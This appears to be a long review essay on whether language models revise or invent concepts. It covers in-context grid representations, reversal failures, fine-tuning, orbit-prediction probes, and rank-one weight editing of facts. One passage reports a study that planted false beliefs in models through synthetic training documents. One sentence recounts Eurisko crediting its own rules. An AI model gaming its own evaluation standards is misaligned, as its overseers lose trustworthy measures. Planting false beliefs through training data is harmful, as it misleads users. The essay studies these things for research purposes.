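Interventions show that the map affects the model's predictions. Park and colleagues changed the vector at the last word so that its first two components matched those of a different word on the grid. Llama's top prediction was then a neighbour of that other word in 57% of cases, compared with 17% when they changed nothing. When they matched three components, this rose to 68%.

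Ransome (2026), in *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, erased a three-dimensional subspace containing the map, which lowered the probability on valid neighbours from 89.4% to 69.5%. Erasing a random subspace of the same size had no effect. Switching off the 32 strongest previous-token heads lowered the probability to 28%, and erasing the subspace as well lowered it to 20%, close to the 18.8% expected from guessing. Ransome concludes that the geometry accounts for a significant part of the copying heads' contribution, but not all of it. This reading is sensible, but it leaves open whether Llama uses words' positions on the map. The vectors contain information about which words are neighbours, and a copying mechanism could use that information without computing where a word lies on the grid.

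Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, looked for evidence that copying can't explain. They alternated stretches of a walk on a grid with stretches of a walk on a ring made of the same 16 words. When the two were equally common, both graphs appeared in Llama's activations, in orthogonal subspaces. They argue that copying would have produced a single blend of the two, but this remains a conjecture because they do not report a simulation of neighbour mixing on two graphs. Their energy measure, on which lower values mean a better fit, also rose slightly with longer contexts, from 0.785 to 0.828, although the ring became easier to see on the map.

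They then took the vector at the last word of a grid walk and transplanted it into a ring walk that ended in the same word. At layer 30, this transferred almost all of the model's preference for grid neighbours, and it raised the scores even of neighbours that had never appeared next to that word in the ring walk. But Llama had already processed the grid walk when it produced this vector, so a copying mechanism could have put those neighbours into it. To avoid part of this problem, a second intervention added the average difference between grid and ring vectors to new ring contexts. This shifted the preference about 45% of the way towards the grid, while random vectors of the same length shifted it by 2%. The method had trouble with individual links the model hadn't seen. Kowalyshyn and colleagues conclude that copying and a representation of the whole graph operate in parallel.

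Models probably trace graphs mostly by copying, though the map also contributes. A model can do well at the task without revising any concept, because every correct answer is in the text. Stronger evidence of revision has to come from questions about words that never appear side by side in the walk.

### Representations that stay inert

Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) designed such questions in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*. They call a representation deployable if it plays a causal role in the model's response to the context that produced it, and inert otherwise. It is flexibly deployable if the model can also use it in other contexts. They studied three Gemma 3 models and OLMo-2-13b, all with publicly available weights, on grids and straight lines of words.

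Their first experiment changed only where the walk appeared. The models reliably continued the walk with a valid neighbour when it was part of their own reply, but struggled when it was in the user's message and they had to give the next word in their reply. The words' vectors matched the graph equally well in both cases. The copying explanation would predict this difference, because the current token when the reply begins is a formatting marker instead of the last word of the walk, so an induction head would search for earlier occurrences of the marker.

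The second experiment added a rule. After the walk, the models saw pairs of words such as "city" and "wing", where the second word was always two places below the first on the grid. They then had to apply the rule to a new word. The example pairs also showed which direction counted as down, since rotating or flipping the grid does not change which words are neighbours. Words two places apart never follow each other in the walk, so looking up a word's successor gives the wrong answer.

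On 4 × 4 grids, the models reached about 40% accuracy, both for this rule and for a simpler one in which the second word was one place below the first. Shortcuts would do almost as well. For the one-step rule, guessing any word seen next to the given one is right a third of the time. For the two-step rule, a model could use elimination without knowing the grid. Only eight pairs fit the rule, and together they use each of the 16 words once. Six example pairs and the question account for 13 words, so a random guess among the remaining three is also right a third of the time.

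When the prompt stated each word's coordinates, some of the models scored above 75% on the same 4 × 4 problems, so the rules themselves were not too hard. The models had trouble using what they had learned from the walk. Lepori and colleagues found that when words from the walk reappeared in the example pairs, their vectors matched the grid less well than they had during the walk, and longer walks did not help.

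The order of layers may be part of the reason. A word's place on the grid becomes clear only in the deeper layers, and the early layers cannot use that information when the word occurs again. Lepori and colleagues suggest that training models for this purpose, or making deep-layer information available to earlier layers, might partly solve the problem.

A reasoning model can also work out the grid in writing. It could list each word's neighbours, identify the corners as the four words with only two neighbours, and fill in the rest. Lepori and colleagues gave the rule task to GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with walks of 1,500 words. These models did better than the open ones on lines, but their accuracy collapsed on grids. When the coordinates were stated, both Gemini models were almost perfect. When asked to describe the structure behind a walk, they often, but not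 always, recognised a grid of the right size. A description counted as correct even if it didn't say where any word belonged. Telling the models the size of the grid improved their accuracy on the rule task, though not to 100%.

Limiting Gemini 2.5 Pro to a short chain of reasoning generally lowered its scores, but preventing Gemini 2.5 Flash from reasoning in writing sometimes raised them. Much stronger models have appeared since these 2025 models, but for their time, these results are some of the best evidence the critics have. The models had all the information they needed and could apply the rule, but they rarely turned the walk into a representation they could reason with.

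### Demonstrations from other worlds

Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026), a team that includes Park, replied in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*. They kept the two-step rule and put solved problems, or demonstrations, before the question. Each demonstration consisted of a walk, example pairs and a correct answer, and each came from a different "world", meaning a different assignment of fruit names to places on the grid. "Lime" might be in a corner in one world and in the centre in the next. Facts about one world don't help with another, so the demonstrations can teach only how to approach the problem.

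With up to 32 demonstrations, accuracy rose on every type of grid tested, in nine models from seven families. It rose even when the demonstrations used graphs with a different shape from the one in the question. Demonstrations that left out the walks or gave random answers helped less.

Lepori and colleagues had tried something similar without success. Their prompt contained three rounds of walks and example pairs, but all three used the same words in the same places, so the model got more information about one world but no evidence that the procedure carries over to others. This plausibly explains the different results, but the studies also used different models and numbers of demonstrations, so the comparison can't establish it as the cause.

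Matsutani and colleagues found no sign that demonstrations helped the model build a better map in the three Qwen3 models they studied most closely. Linear probes recovered which words were neighbours about equally well with and without demonstrations, and the normalised energy hardly changed. Demonstrations did shift the words' vectors in a direction almost at right angles to the subspace that held the map, and they also changed the subspace itself. A probe trained with demonstrations could not recover the map from a run without them. At the same time, the vectors of words in the example pairs, where Lepori and colleagues had found degradation, came to match the grid better.

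To test whether the models used the map, Matsutani and colleagues erased the subspace containing it and compared the damage with that from erasing a random subspace of the same size. For Qwen3-4B on a 4 × 4 grid, the probability of the correct answer fell by roughly these proportions:

| Demonstrations | Map erased | Random subspace erased |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11% | 20% |
| 16 | 10% | 5% |

Erasing the map did less damage than a random erasure when there were no demonstrations, as one would expect if the model wasn't using the map, but more damage when there were 16. The damage relative to the random erasure rose in all 15 combinations of model and graph, and the rise was statistically significant in 12. However, the absolute damage from erasing the map rose in only 8 of the 15, and nearly all of the relative change in the table comes from the random erasure becoming less harmful. The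 evidence that demonstrations make the map matter more therefore depends on the random erasure being the right comparison. It is strongest for the largest model, Qwen3-14B, where the absolute damage also rose on all five graphs.

The possibility that models answer by elimination is a more serious problem for the claim that they learn to use the map. When Matsutani and colleagues shuffled the words of the final walk, which destroys the information about neighbours, the Qwen3 models did almost as well. Much of what they had learned from the demonstrations must have been to avoid words already used in the example pairs. Elimination doesn't explain everything, because when the models chose one of the three remaining words, they were right more than a third of the time, which is better than chance.

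Commercial models from 2026 did much better. Matsutani and colleagues tested GPT-6.1-Terra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.7-Plus with written reasoning switched off or set to low, and allowed at most 16 tokens for the answer. GPT-6.1-Terra exceeded 80% with 32 demonstrations. Shuffling the final walk clearly lowered these models' scores, so they were using the order of the words. Nobody outside the companies can inspect the models' activations, so the evidence from activations comes from weaker models than the best behavioural evidence.

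These results count against the claim that a transformer cannot use relations it has just learned. However, people chose the demonstrations and so, in Roitblat's terms, supplied the knowledge that this is a problem about positions on a grid. They supplied less than in his examples, because the demonstrations don't reveal what the hidden structure is or where any word belongs. People also solve unfamiliar puzzles more easily after seeing a few solved ones. Still, a model that needs several demonstrations before it uses what it has represented falls short of changing its representation because the problem requires it.

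### Learning the rules of a new environment

Matsutani and colleagues found that demonstrations from different worlds also helped models predict legal moves in the board game Othello and choose actions on unfamiliar websites. On the grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, the models coloured more cells correctly. This measure is lenient because copying the input grid gets more than half of the cells right.

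ARC-AGI-3 is a more demanding test made up of small interactive environments whose rules the player has to discover by acting. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, reports that people can solve all the environments. The best model scored about 0.5% when the foundation released the test in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September.

Astra's score depends heavily on the harness, the software that connects a model to the environment. The 62.7% comes from the foundation's standard harness, which the foundation treats as the fair basis for comparing models. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9% with a harness that uses OpenAI's own features for managing the context. The 37-point difference suggests that success depends a great deal on what the system keeps in the model's context as the game goes on.

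Either score is hard to reconcile with the view that language models can only apply relations they learned in training. But we can't tell from the scores how Astra keeps track of the rules. It may form an in-context representation and use it, write down each rule and reread it, or do some of both. The method matters little for whether the system can adapt, but a behavioural score that leaves it unknown cannot settle whether transformers have an internal defect that writing and software merely compensate for.

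### Revision and drift

A model's representations can also change when nobody has set it a task. In January 2026, researchers reported that the directions that represent factuality in a model's activations can shift during a conversation. This could be useful flexibility or a loss of stability, depending on what causes the shift and how far it spreads.

If a user proposes a variant of chess in which knights move like bishops, "knights move diagonally" becomes true within that game. A model that revises its concept of a knight should infer the consequences, for example that a knight can no longer leave the squares of its starting colour. If the user then asks about a famous game from 1972, the model should apply the ordinary rule again. The revision has a reason, and it affects only what that reason covers. The model's concepts have drifted if it instead gives the variant rule in answers about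 ordinary chess, or accepts unrelated false statements because the conversation has become fanciful.

The shuffled week has some features of a good revision, since the new order came from the context and the old one remained available. However, Park and colleagues didn't test whether Llama could switch between the two orders on request, the ability that would matter in the chess example.

A model can start representing a concept in a different direction without the concept's meaning changing. In the Qwen3 models, the map of the grid moved to a different subspace while the arrangement of the words stayed almost the same, and a probe trained in one setting failed in the other. A factuality probe trained on the start of conversations could fail later on for the same reason, or because the model now represents a false statement as true. To tell these apart, researchers can train a second probe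 on late stages of conversations, using statements whose truth the conversation doesn't affect. If the second probe classifies those statements correctly where the first one fails, the model still represents the same judgements, but in a different direction. Researchers can then intervene along the new direction to test whether the model's answers depend on it.

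## Lasting revision of concepts and the invention of new ones

A model's weights stay the same during a conversation, so anything it works out is lost when the conversation ends unless someone trains the model further or saves the result where the model will read it again. Developers routinely do both, but the depth of the resulting changes is less clear.

### Pluto and three kinds of change

In 2012 astronomers announced a fifth moon of Pluto, a new fact that changed hardly any answers except those about Pluto's moons. Six years earlier, the International Astronomical Union had revised the category of planet to require that a planet orbit the Sun, be nearly round because of its own gravity and have cleared other bodies from the neighbourhood of its orbit. Pluto doesn't meet the last condition, so it became a dwarf planet. A new concept can do more than a new fact or a revised category, by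 making other problems easier. Kepler had described the planets' orbits as ellipses, but Newton's concept of gravitational force explained those orbits as well as tides and falling apples.

Someone who revises the category properly changes some answers and leaves others alone.

| Question | Answer before 2006 | Answer now |
|---|---|---|
| How many planets orbit the Sun? | Nine | Eight |
| Which planet is the smallest? | Pluto | Mercury |
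| How long does Pluto take to orbit the Sun? | About 248 years | About 248 years |
| How many planets did textbooks list in 1990? | Nine | Nine |

A model that has learned only the sentence "Pluto is a dwarf planet" may still identify Pluto as the smallest planet. If a model instead replaces "nine planets" with "eight planets" everywhere, it will misreport the contents of older textbooks, which counted nine.

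Current models answer such questions well, but they were trained on text that already spelled out the consequences. A real test would train a model further on a category change that is fictional or more recent than its original training text. Researchers would then count how many of the answers that should change do change, and how many of the others stay the same.

### Edited facts and reversed facts

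Tests of this kind began with single facts. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen et al., 2024) examined methods that change a model's weights to replace one fact. If the new fact is that a man has a son, the model should also infer that his daughter has a brother. The edited models often failed to make such inferences, and stating the new fact in the prompt worked better.

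Models can miss an even more immediate consequence, the same fact in reverse. In 2023, Lukas Berglund and colleagues found that models trained on "A is B" often could not infer "B is A", a failure they named the reversal curse. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time.

*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that the phrase "B is A" can mislead. "Pluto is a dwarf planet" doesn't imply that every dwarf planet is Pluto, so a model should not infer this. A fair test needs a relation with a definite inverse. For example, a model that has learned "Pluto's largest moon is Charon" should be able to complete "Charon is the largest moon of".

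The failure is unsurprising given how ordinary training works. Training on the sentence about Pluto's largest moon adjusts the weights so that "Charon" becomes more likely after "Pluto", but it doesn't reward the model for producing "Pluto" after "Charon". Masked training does reward this, because it hides words anywhere in a sentence and has the model restore them.

Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) compared two forms of masked training on four reversal benchmarks in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*. The models succeeded only when training had explicitly made them predict the entity they would later have to name. Probes and distances between vectors suggested that the models then stored the two directions of a fact as separate entries. If so, masked training can produce correct answers in both directions without the model storing a single fact that it can use in both. Correcting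 the fact later might then require changing both entries.

*Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proposes a remedy for the reversal curse in models that predict the next token. A remedy for reversals alone would not address the other consequences of a new fact, such as the daughter's new brother.

### Learning from context and learning by fine-tuning

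Berglund and colleagues also noted that models can reverse a statement if it is in their context. In *On the Generalization of Language Models from In-Context Learning and Finetuning*, Andrew Lampinen and colleagues (2025) gave models the same made-up information either in the prompt or through fine-tuning, which means further training on a small dataset. The models generally reversed statements and made simple deductions more flexibly when the information was in the prompt, but fine-tuning could also lead to reversals when the facts belonged to a larger body of knowledge.

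Attention is a plausible explanation. When "Charon" recurs in a text, an attention head can attend to the earlier sentence about Pluto's largest moon, but a fact stored in the weights has no position in the text to attend to.

A fact's presence in the context is still no guarantee. *Modeling Language as a Sequence of Thoughts* (2025) tested small models on statements such as "The son of Michael is John". It measured their preference between the two names as

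Δ = log p(correct name) − log p(wrong name)

GPT-2 tended to prefer the wrong name on the reversed question, which gives a negative Δ. A new model that builds a representation of each sentence had a Δ closer to zero, the value at which a model prefers neither name.

Lampinen and colleagues suggest combining in-context learning with fine-tuning. A model first draws conclusions from the new information in its context, and developers then add those conclusions to the fine-tuning data. The model can then learn consequences that it would not have learned from fine-tuning on the original statement alone.

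In *Believe It or Not*, Stewart Slocum and colleagues (2025) trained models on many artificial documents that treated a false claim as true. The models often used the claim when answering questions several steps removed from it, and defended it when challenged. Editing the weights directly did not have this effect. However, claims that contradicted basic knowledge about the world remained fragile.

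Further training can also connect pieces of information that no single document brings together. Johannes Treutlein and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a model on distances between known cities and a city referred to only by a new name. The model could then identify the city as Paris and answer questions about it. It did more than store sentences, but it already had the concept of Paris and only had to connect the new name to it.

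These studies show that further training can change many inferences, especially when the training text spells out some of the consequences. None of them redefined a category the way the astronomers did. A redefinition conflicts with many statements the model has already learned, so it may resemble Slocum's fragile cases more than the successful ones. Lasting revision of a category is therefore plausible but not yet demonstrated.

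### The inductive-bias probe

Kepler's ellipses and Newton's law give nearly the same predictions for a planet's path, so good predictions don't show which of them a model has learned. The difference appears on new tasks, where the concept of force is useful and ellipses often aren't. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) builds a test on this difference.

Every learner has an inductive bias, a tendency to fill gaps in its data in some ways rather than others. The probe measures whether a model fills those gaps in a way that matches a given theory. In Newtonian mechanics, for example, the state of a solar system consists of its bodies' masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The researchers invent many small tasks whose answers depend only on the state, fine-tune a separate copy of the model on each task, and test each copy on new cases. If the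 model extrapolates from the state, the copies should give similar answers for similar states across tasks, and usually different answers for different states.

Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on the orbits in 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly. They then fine-tuned it on 100 tasks with 100 examples each. The fine-tuned copies often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for very similar ones.

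Another experiment concerned gravitational force, which according to Newton is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. The researchers fine-tuned the model to predict the strength of the force and had a program search for a formula that matched the model's predictions. On five sets of solar systems, the program found five different formulas, including cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. Using predictions from a simple method with access to the true states, the program found Newton's law all five times.

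They also ran a small test on three commercial reasoning models of 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received a planet's position at 450 times and the strength of the force at ten of them, without being told that these numbers were forces. Most of their estimates of the force at the other times were poor. Since such models can state Newton's law, knowing a concept is evidently a separate ability from recognising when to use it.

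In the board game Othello, the probe's scores missed something useful that a transformer had learned about the board from training on games. The probe measures whether a model gives the same answers for move sequences that lead to the same board, and different answers for those that lead to different boards. The transformer scored about the same as an untrained one on the first measure (0.70 against 0.71) and worse on the second (0.62 against 0.84). Yet when both learned to judge which colour had more pieces, the model trained on games reached 95.6% accuracy and the other 75.4%.

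Vafa and colleagues suggest that the models group together boards that allow the same next moves. A model asked to reconstruct the board often got it wrong but placed enough pieces correctly to work out the legal moves. Such a representation is adequate for the original task but only partly so for others.

### Replies about the orbits

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trace the failure partly to how Vafa's team encoded the positions. The team divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and gave each interval its own token, whose vector started out random. The model therefore had to learn which intervals were next to each other, and it learned this only roughly. Liu and colleagues instead gave the model the coordinates as numbers and added noise during training, which kept small errors from building up.

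A transformer that could see 100 earlier positions then learned ellipses. Probes could read the parameters of the ellipse from its activations almost perfectly, and force less well. When the model could see only two positions, the result was reversed. The equation of motion suggests why:

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a Δt²

Here r is the planet's position, Δt is the time between observations and a is the acceleration due to gravity. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, so a model given only two positions has to work out something like the acceleration to predict the curve. A model given a long history can extend an ellipse instead.

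This shows that the transformer architecture doesn't prevent a model from representing force. But people who already knew Newton's laws chose the two-position limit, and the model that fitted ellipses made better long-range predictions. Nothing in the training objective favoured the more general concept. Liu and colleagues also relied on probes alone, so the model may not use the information about force.

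Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues object in *The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026) that fine-tuning changes the model it is supposed to measure. They repeated the orbit experiment and trained a linear probe on the activations without changing the weights. On solar systems unlike those in training, the probe's estimates of force correlated at 0.91 with the true values. After full fine-tuning, the model's own estimates correlated at only 0.05. Its deeper layers had lost information about the planets' speed and distance but kept information about mass.

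Internò and colleagues blame the narrow fine-tuning data, in which every star had the same mass. That explanation fits the tests on our solar system better than it fits the search for formulas, for which Vafa's team used stars of many masses. The probe was also trained on examples of the correct force, so its success doesn't show that the model had formed the concept and was using it.

Even if their criticism is right, their result is discouraging for lasting revision, because fine-tuning is one of the main ways to make a model learn something permanently. If the orbit model already had useful information about force, fine-tuning it on force destroyed much of that information. *Do Physics Foundation Models Learn Generalizable Physics?* (2026) also found unreliable transfer in models of other physical systems. It tested five architectures on eight kinds of physical dynamics and found that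 more data, pretraining and larger models helped in some conditions but did not reliably remove the failures.

### The vocabulary gap and the verifier gap

Cao and Yang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Representations*, base a general argument on such failures. They write that AI systems work within a frame that is "typically fixed and supplied in advance". The frame includes a system's concepts, the solutions it can search through and the standard of success.

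The vocabulary gap is the difficulty of inventing new primitives, or basic concepts, and stabilising them for later use. Cao and Yang set two conditions for a useful primitive π. The first is that it must save more description than it costs across a family of tasks:

L(π) + Σ L′(f) < Σ L(f)

L(π) is the length of the primitive's definition. L(f) is the length of the shortest solution to task f that the solver can find within its search budget, and L′(f) is that length once the primitive is available. Suppose defining a checkerboard colouring takes 90 symbols and shortens each tiling proof from 100 symbols to 30. For one puzzle, adding the definition raises the total from 100 symbols to 120, but for 20 puzzles it reduces the total from 2,000 to 690.

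The second condition is that the primitive must make some previously unsolvable tasks solvable with the same search budget. The colouring does this for boards too large for trial and error. The two conditions need a small repair because Cao and Yang count a solution that the solver can't find as infinitely long. A single unsolvable task therefore makes the right-hand side of the first condition infinite, so a primitive that makes every task solvable passes that condition however long its definition is. Comparing lengths only for tasks that were already solvable would fix this.

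The verifier gap is the difficulty of judging a new conceptual primitive before its value is clear. Sometimes the standard is clear but the evidence takes years to arrive, as with a new drug. In harder cases, people can't state the tasks that would justify the concept until they have the concept itself. Cao and Yang give the example of entropy, whose value was shown by later theories and technologies.

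Another danger is that a system able to revise its own standards may keep rules because they assign credit to themselves. This happened in Eurisko, a 1980s program that could change the rules it used to judge its own ideas.

Cao and Yang use the two gaps to rank systems on a ladder of innovation autonomy.

| Level | What the system does | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Looks for a solution in a fixed space, with no loop for improving it | Chat assistants, chain-of-thought prompting |
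| L1 | Improves its candidates repeatedly, using a fixed test | FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, which evolve programs; theorem provers with a checker |
| L2 | Adds abstractions or explores research ideas within a domain and standards that people supply | DreamCoder, AI co-scientists |
| L3 | Invents and reuses concepts across domains and revises its standards of success | None |

### Whether the frame really is fixed

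DreamCoder is an exception that Cao and Yang acknowledge. It solves programming tasks, turns recurring pieces of code into library functions and uses these to solve later tasks. It also trains on what it has found, so the new functions influence how it searches. DreamCoder thus expands its own vocabulary, although people choose the tasks and the test of success.

Recent theorem provers also fit poorly at L1, where primitives supposedly don't change. In AutoformBench, most of GPT-6 Astra's successful solutions introduced new definitions. People had fixed the theorem and the rules of Lean, but the model added some of the concepts in these proofs, which shows that a system can extend the frame it is given.

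Most of those definitions may be useful in only one proof, and would then fail the condition that a concept shorten descriptions across many tasks. Researchers could test this by deleting a definition and giving the model the same budget for a set of related theorems. If the model solves fewer of them, the definition was useful for more than one proof. The Fermat project's graph of theorems would suit the same experiment, because many agents built on one another's results.

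The claim that models inherit all their concepts is also hard to test. Cao and Yang imagine a model with no mathematical training that sees five apples, seven chairs and three people, and ask whether it would invent the concept of number. They say no current system does this, but they report no experiment and describe their framework as mainly conceptual.

Their claim is stronger for standards of success than for vocabulary. In the Lean projects, the kernel checked whether a proof was correct, and people decided which theorem was worth proving. The agents could add concepts but did not need to assess whether a concept would still matter after the project ended.

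### Open problems in mathematics

Mathematics offers a harder test, because some problems have no known solution that a model could have memorised. The Erdős set of FrontierMath, a benchmark from the research organisation Epoch AI, contains 68 open problems. Someone still has to check that a solution is new as well as correct. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems, but it had only found existing solutions in the literature.

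On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model and introduced them in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. The claimed results include one about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function and a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture. Many of the manuscripts come with Lean proofs. OpenAI warns that results without one could contain errors, and independent mathematicians have not had time to check most of them.

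Even with a Lean proof, people must check that the formal statement matches the manuscript's claim and that nobody had proved it before. One such proof that solves an open problem by changing the representation is enough to refute Roitblat's prediction that models could not solve an insight problem whose answer nobody knows.

A new proof may or may not contain a new concept. Mathematicians had long asked which equations they could solve with formulas like the one for quadratic equations. Évariste Galois answered this question with the concept of a group, which later proved useful throughout mathematics and physics. Solving a supplied problem stated in older terms can therefore produce a new concept. Galois's main paper on the subject was published only in 1846, 14 years after his death, and the concept's wider value took even longer to emerge.

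Nobody knows yet whether the 722 manuscripts contain anything comparable. Counting solved problems in the Erdős set wouldn't settle this, because a proof with a reusable idea counts the same as one without. Researchers could start by checking whether definitions from one manuscript recur in others and shorten their proofs. Stronger evidence would be mathematicians adopting one of these definitions for problems the model never worked on.

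### Notes, libraries and other external memory

A system can keep a new concept without changing its weights by writing the definition in a file and reading it again later. Cao and Yang argue that such a store is necessary because abstractions in a context otherwise disappear. They also want the system to test stored concepts repeatedly, delete those that don't help and eventually train the model on the ones that do.

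Notes have an advantage over fine-tuning because the model reads them as context, and it tends to draw consequences more flexibly from information in context. An assistant that learned astronomy before 2006 could keep a note with the new definition of a planet and, with the note in context, work out that Mercury is now the smallest planet. If the system didn't retrieve the note, the assistant would go back to counting nine planets. A system that retrieved the note by matching the word "Pluto" could easily miss it when asked about the smallest planet.

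Code libraries are more dependable once a program calls them, because a function does the same thing every time. But the model still has to recognise that a new problem needs the function, so the reasoning models' difficulty with unlabelled forces could recur with a concept in a library.

Notes in external memory change what the transformer and its memory can do together, much as a notebook affects what a scientist can do. But they leave the transformer itself unchanged, so they can't show that it revises its own concepts. To be credited with the revision, the combined system should decide what to record, find the record when it matters and correct it when it fails. If people write the notes and choose when the model sees them, they have done much of the revising.

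Moving successful notes into the weights would make them available without a search, but it would also bring back the problems of fine-tuning. The orbit model, for example, lost information about speed and distance when it was trained on a narrow set of examples. A system that trained itself on its notes would have to check that each update hadn't degraded what it had learned earlier.

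## Reading knowledge out of a model's weights

Checking whether an update has damaged a model's knowledge requires a way to find out what the model knows. This is easy with a database. Suppose a table of landmarks has a row that pairs "Space Needle" with "Seattle". An administrator can find the row, read it and change the city without changing any other row. The program that runs on the database can also look up the city, check that it appears in a table of place names, and use it to calculate the distance to another landmark.

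The row is therefore inspectable in two senses. An investigator can locate, read and edit it from outside, and the system itself can report, check and reuse it. A system can allow one kind of inspection without the other. For example, most people can report that Paris is the capital of France, although no surgeon could find that fact in their brains. Conversely, anyone can read a printed phone book, but the book can't report, check or reuse its own entries.

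A language model has billions of weights, any one of which may contribute to many facts, rather than a separate row for each fact as in a database. *Knowledge Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2024) counts a model as having mastered a fact if it can fill in the missing part of a sentence that states the fact. Current models pass this test for a vast number of facts, but passing it doesn't show where the model stores a fact, or whether anyone could change that fact without changing others.

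### Tracing a fact

Researchers try to locate facts with a method called causal tracing, which Wang and colleagues describe as three runs of the same model. In the clean run, the model receives "The Space Needle is in the city of" and answers "Seattle". In the corrupted run, researchers add noise to the vectors for "Space Needle", and the model loses the answer. In the restoration run, they keep the noise but put back one activation from the clean run, at one position and layer. The effect of that activation is

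p("Seattle" with noise and one activation restored) − p("Seattle" with noise)

Repeating this for every position and layer shows which activations carry the information the answer depends on.

Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced the method in 2022 and applied it to about 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. Noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single vector in a middle layer, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring the output of the feed-forward networks around that layer recovered 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. The team concluded that feed-forward networks in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject as the model finishes reading its name.

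Neel Nanda, who leads research on the internals of language models at Google DeepMind, gives a similar account in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), a set of expert responses to an Anthropic paper. In "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the model first combines "Michael" and "Jordan" at the second name. Feed-forward networks then add much of the information the model has stored about him, including basketball and Chicago, before the text shows which fact is needed. Later layers pick out the sport. Nanda compares the retrieval step to a database lookup.

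Researchers disagree about how far to take that comparison. Wang and colleagues contrast the hypothesis that knowledge sits in particular modules with the hypothesis that it lies in the connections between them. In "The capital of Ireland is Dublin", for example, feed-forward networks enrich the vector for "Ireland", attention carries the relation "capital of" to the last position, and attention heads in later layers extract "Dublin". Under the second hypothesis, the fact depends on all of these steps, and no single matrix contains it.

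### Editing a fact

Meng and colleagues also edited facts directly in the weights. They treated one matrix W in a feed-forward network as a store of pairs. When the model reads "Space Needle", the network produces a vector k, the key, and W turns it into a vector Wk, the value, which carries what the model has retrieved. To move the landmark to another city, one finds the key k* for the subject, works out a value v* that makes the model give the new answer, and replaces W with

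W′ = W + (v* − Wk*)(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

The matrix C summarises which keys are common in ordinary text. Of all the matrices that turn k* into v*, W′ changes the values of those keys the least, measured by the sum of squared changes. The edit is called rank-one because the matrix it adds is a single column multiplied by a single row.

A case with two dimensions shows what the edit does to other keys. Let W and C both be the identity matrix, which leaves vectors unchanged, and let k* = (1, 0) and v* = (0, 1). Then v* − Wk* = (−1, 1), the denominator is 1, and the edited matrix is

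W′ = [0 0; 1 1]

where the semicolon separates the two rows. The key (1, 0) now gives (0, 1), as intended, and the key (0, 1), at right angles to it, still gives (0, 1). But the nearby key (0.8, 0.6), which used to give (0.8, 0.6), now gives (0, 1.4). If that key belonged to another landmark, the edit has changed a fact that nobody wanted to change.

In general, an edit changes the value of a key k by

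(v* − Wk*) × (k*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

The fraction is 1 for the edited key and 0.8 for the nearby one. A better choice of C can make the second fraction smaller. Suppose the nearby key, u = (0.8, 0.6), is very common in ordinary text, so that C is the identity plus 9 times the matrix uuᵀ. The fraction for u then falls from 0.8 to about 0.19. However, the fraction for the rarer key (0, 1), which the first edit left alone, goes from 0 to about −1.02, so its value changes about as much as the edited key's. Real models have thousands of dimensions and can usually avoid such a large trade-off, but the formula protects common keys better than rare ones. In a database, changing one row doesn't affect another, however similar their names are.

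The method often succeeds in changing the targeted fact. Meng's team edited GPT-2 XL to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and the model gave the new location even when they reworded the prompt. However, edited models often fail separate tests of what follows from the new fact.

### Why a successful edit doesn't show where a fact was

In 2023 Peter Hase and colleagues tested whether editing a fact works best where tracing suggests the model stores it. They traced facts one at a time in GPT-J, then edited them at different layers. How strongly tracing pointed to a layer for a given fact had almost no relation to how well an edit there succeeded. Some layers were better for editing than others, but once the layer was known, the tracing result added almost nothing to predictions of an edit's success. Edits also succeeded in layers where tracing had found little.

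The way a transformer works helps explain this. Later layers use whatever the residual stream contains, so an edit in an early layer can supply "Rome" even if the model normally retrieves the tower's location in a later layer. Tracing measures which activations can restore an answer after noise has removed it, but those activations may only pass the information along.

A successful edit therefore doesn't show that researchers have found or removed the original fact. The old association may still be in the weights, with the new one overriding it on the prompts they tried. Barez and colleagues make a similar point about steering, which adds a vector to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Steering may work through pathways the model doesn't normally use to produce that behaviour.

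### Relations as linear maps

Tracing and editing deal with one fact at a time. A database also has columns, which apply the same relation to every row. In 2023 Evan Hernandez and colleagues looked for something comparable in GPT-J. For each of 47 relations, such as the instrument a musician plays, they tested whether one linear map takes the subject's vector to the vector from which the model produces its answer:

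h_answer ≈ A h_subject + b

To find the matrix A, they measured how the answer's vector shifts when the subject's vector changes slightly, and averaged the results over a handful of examples. The map for instruments can then turn the vector for Miles Davis into one from which the model would output "trumpet".

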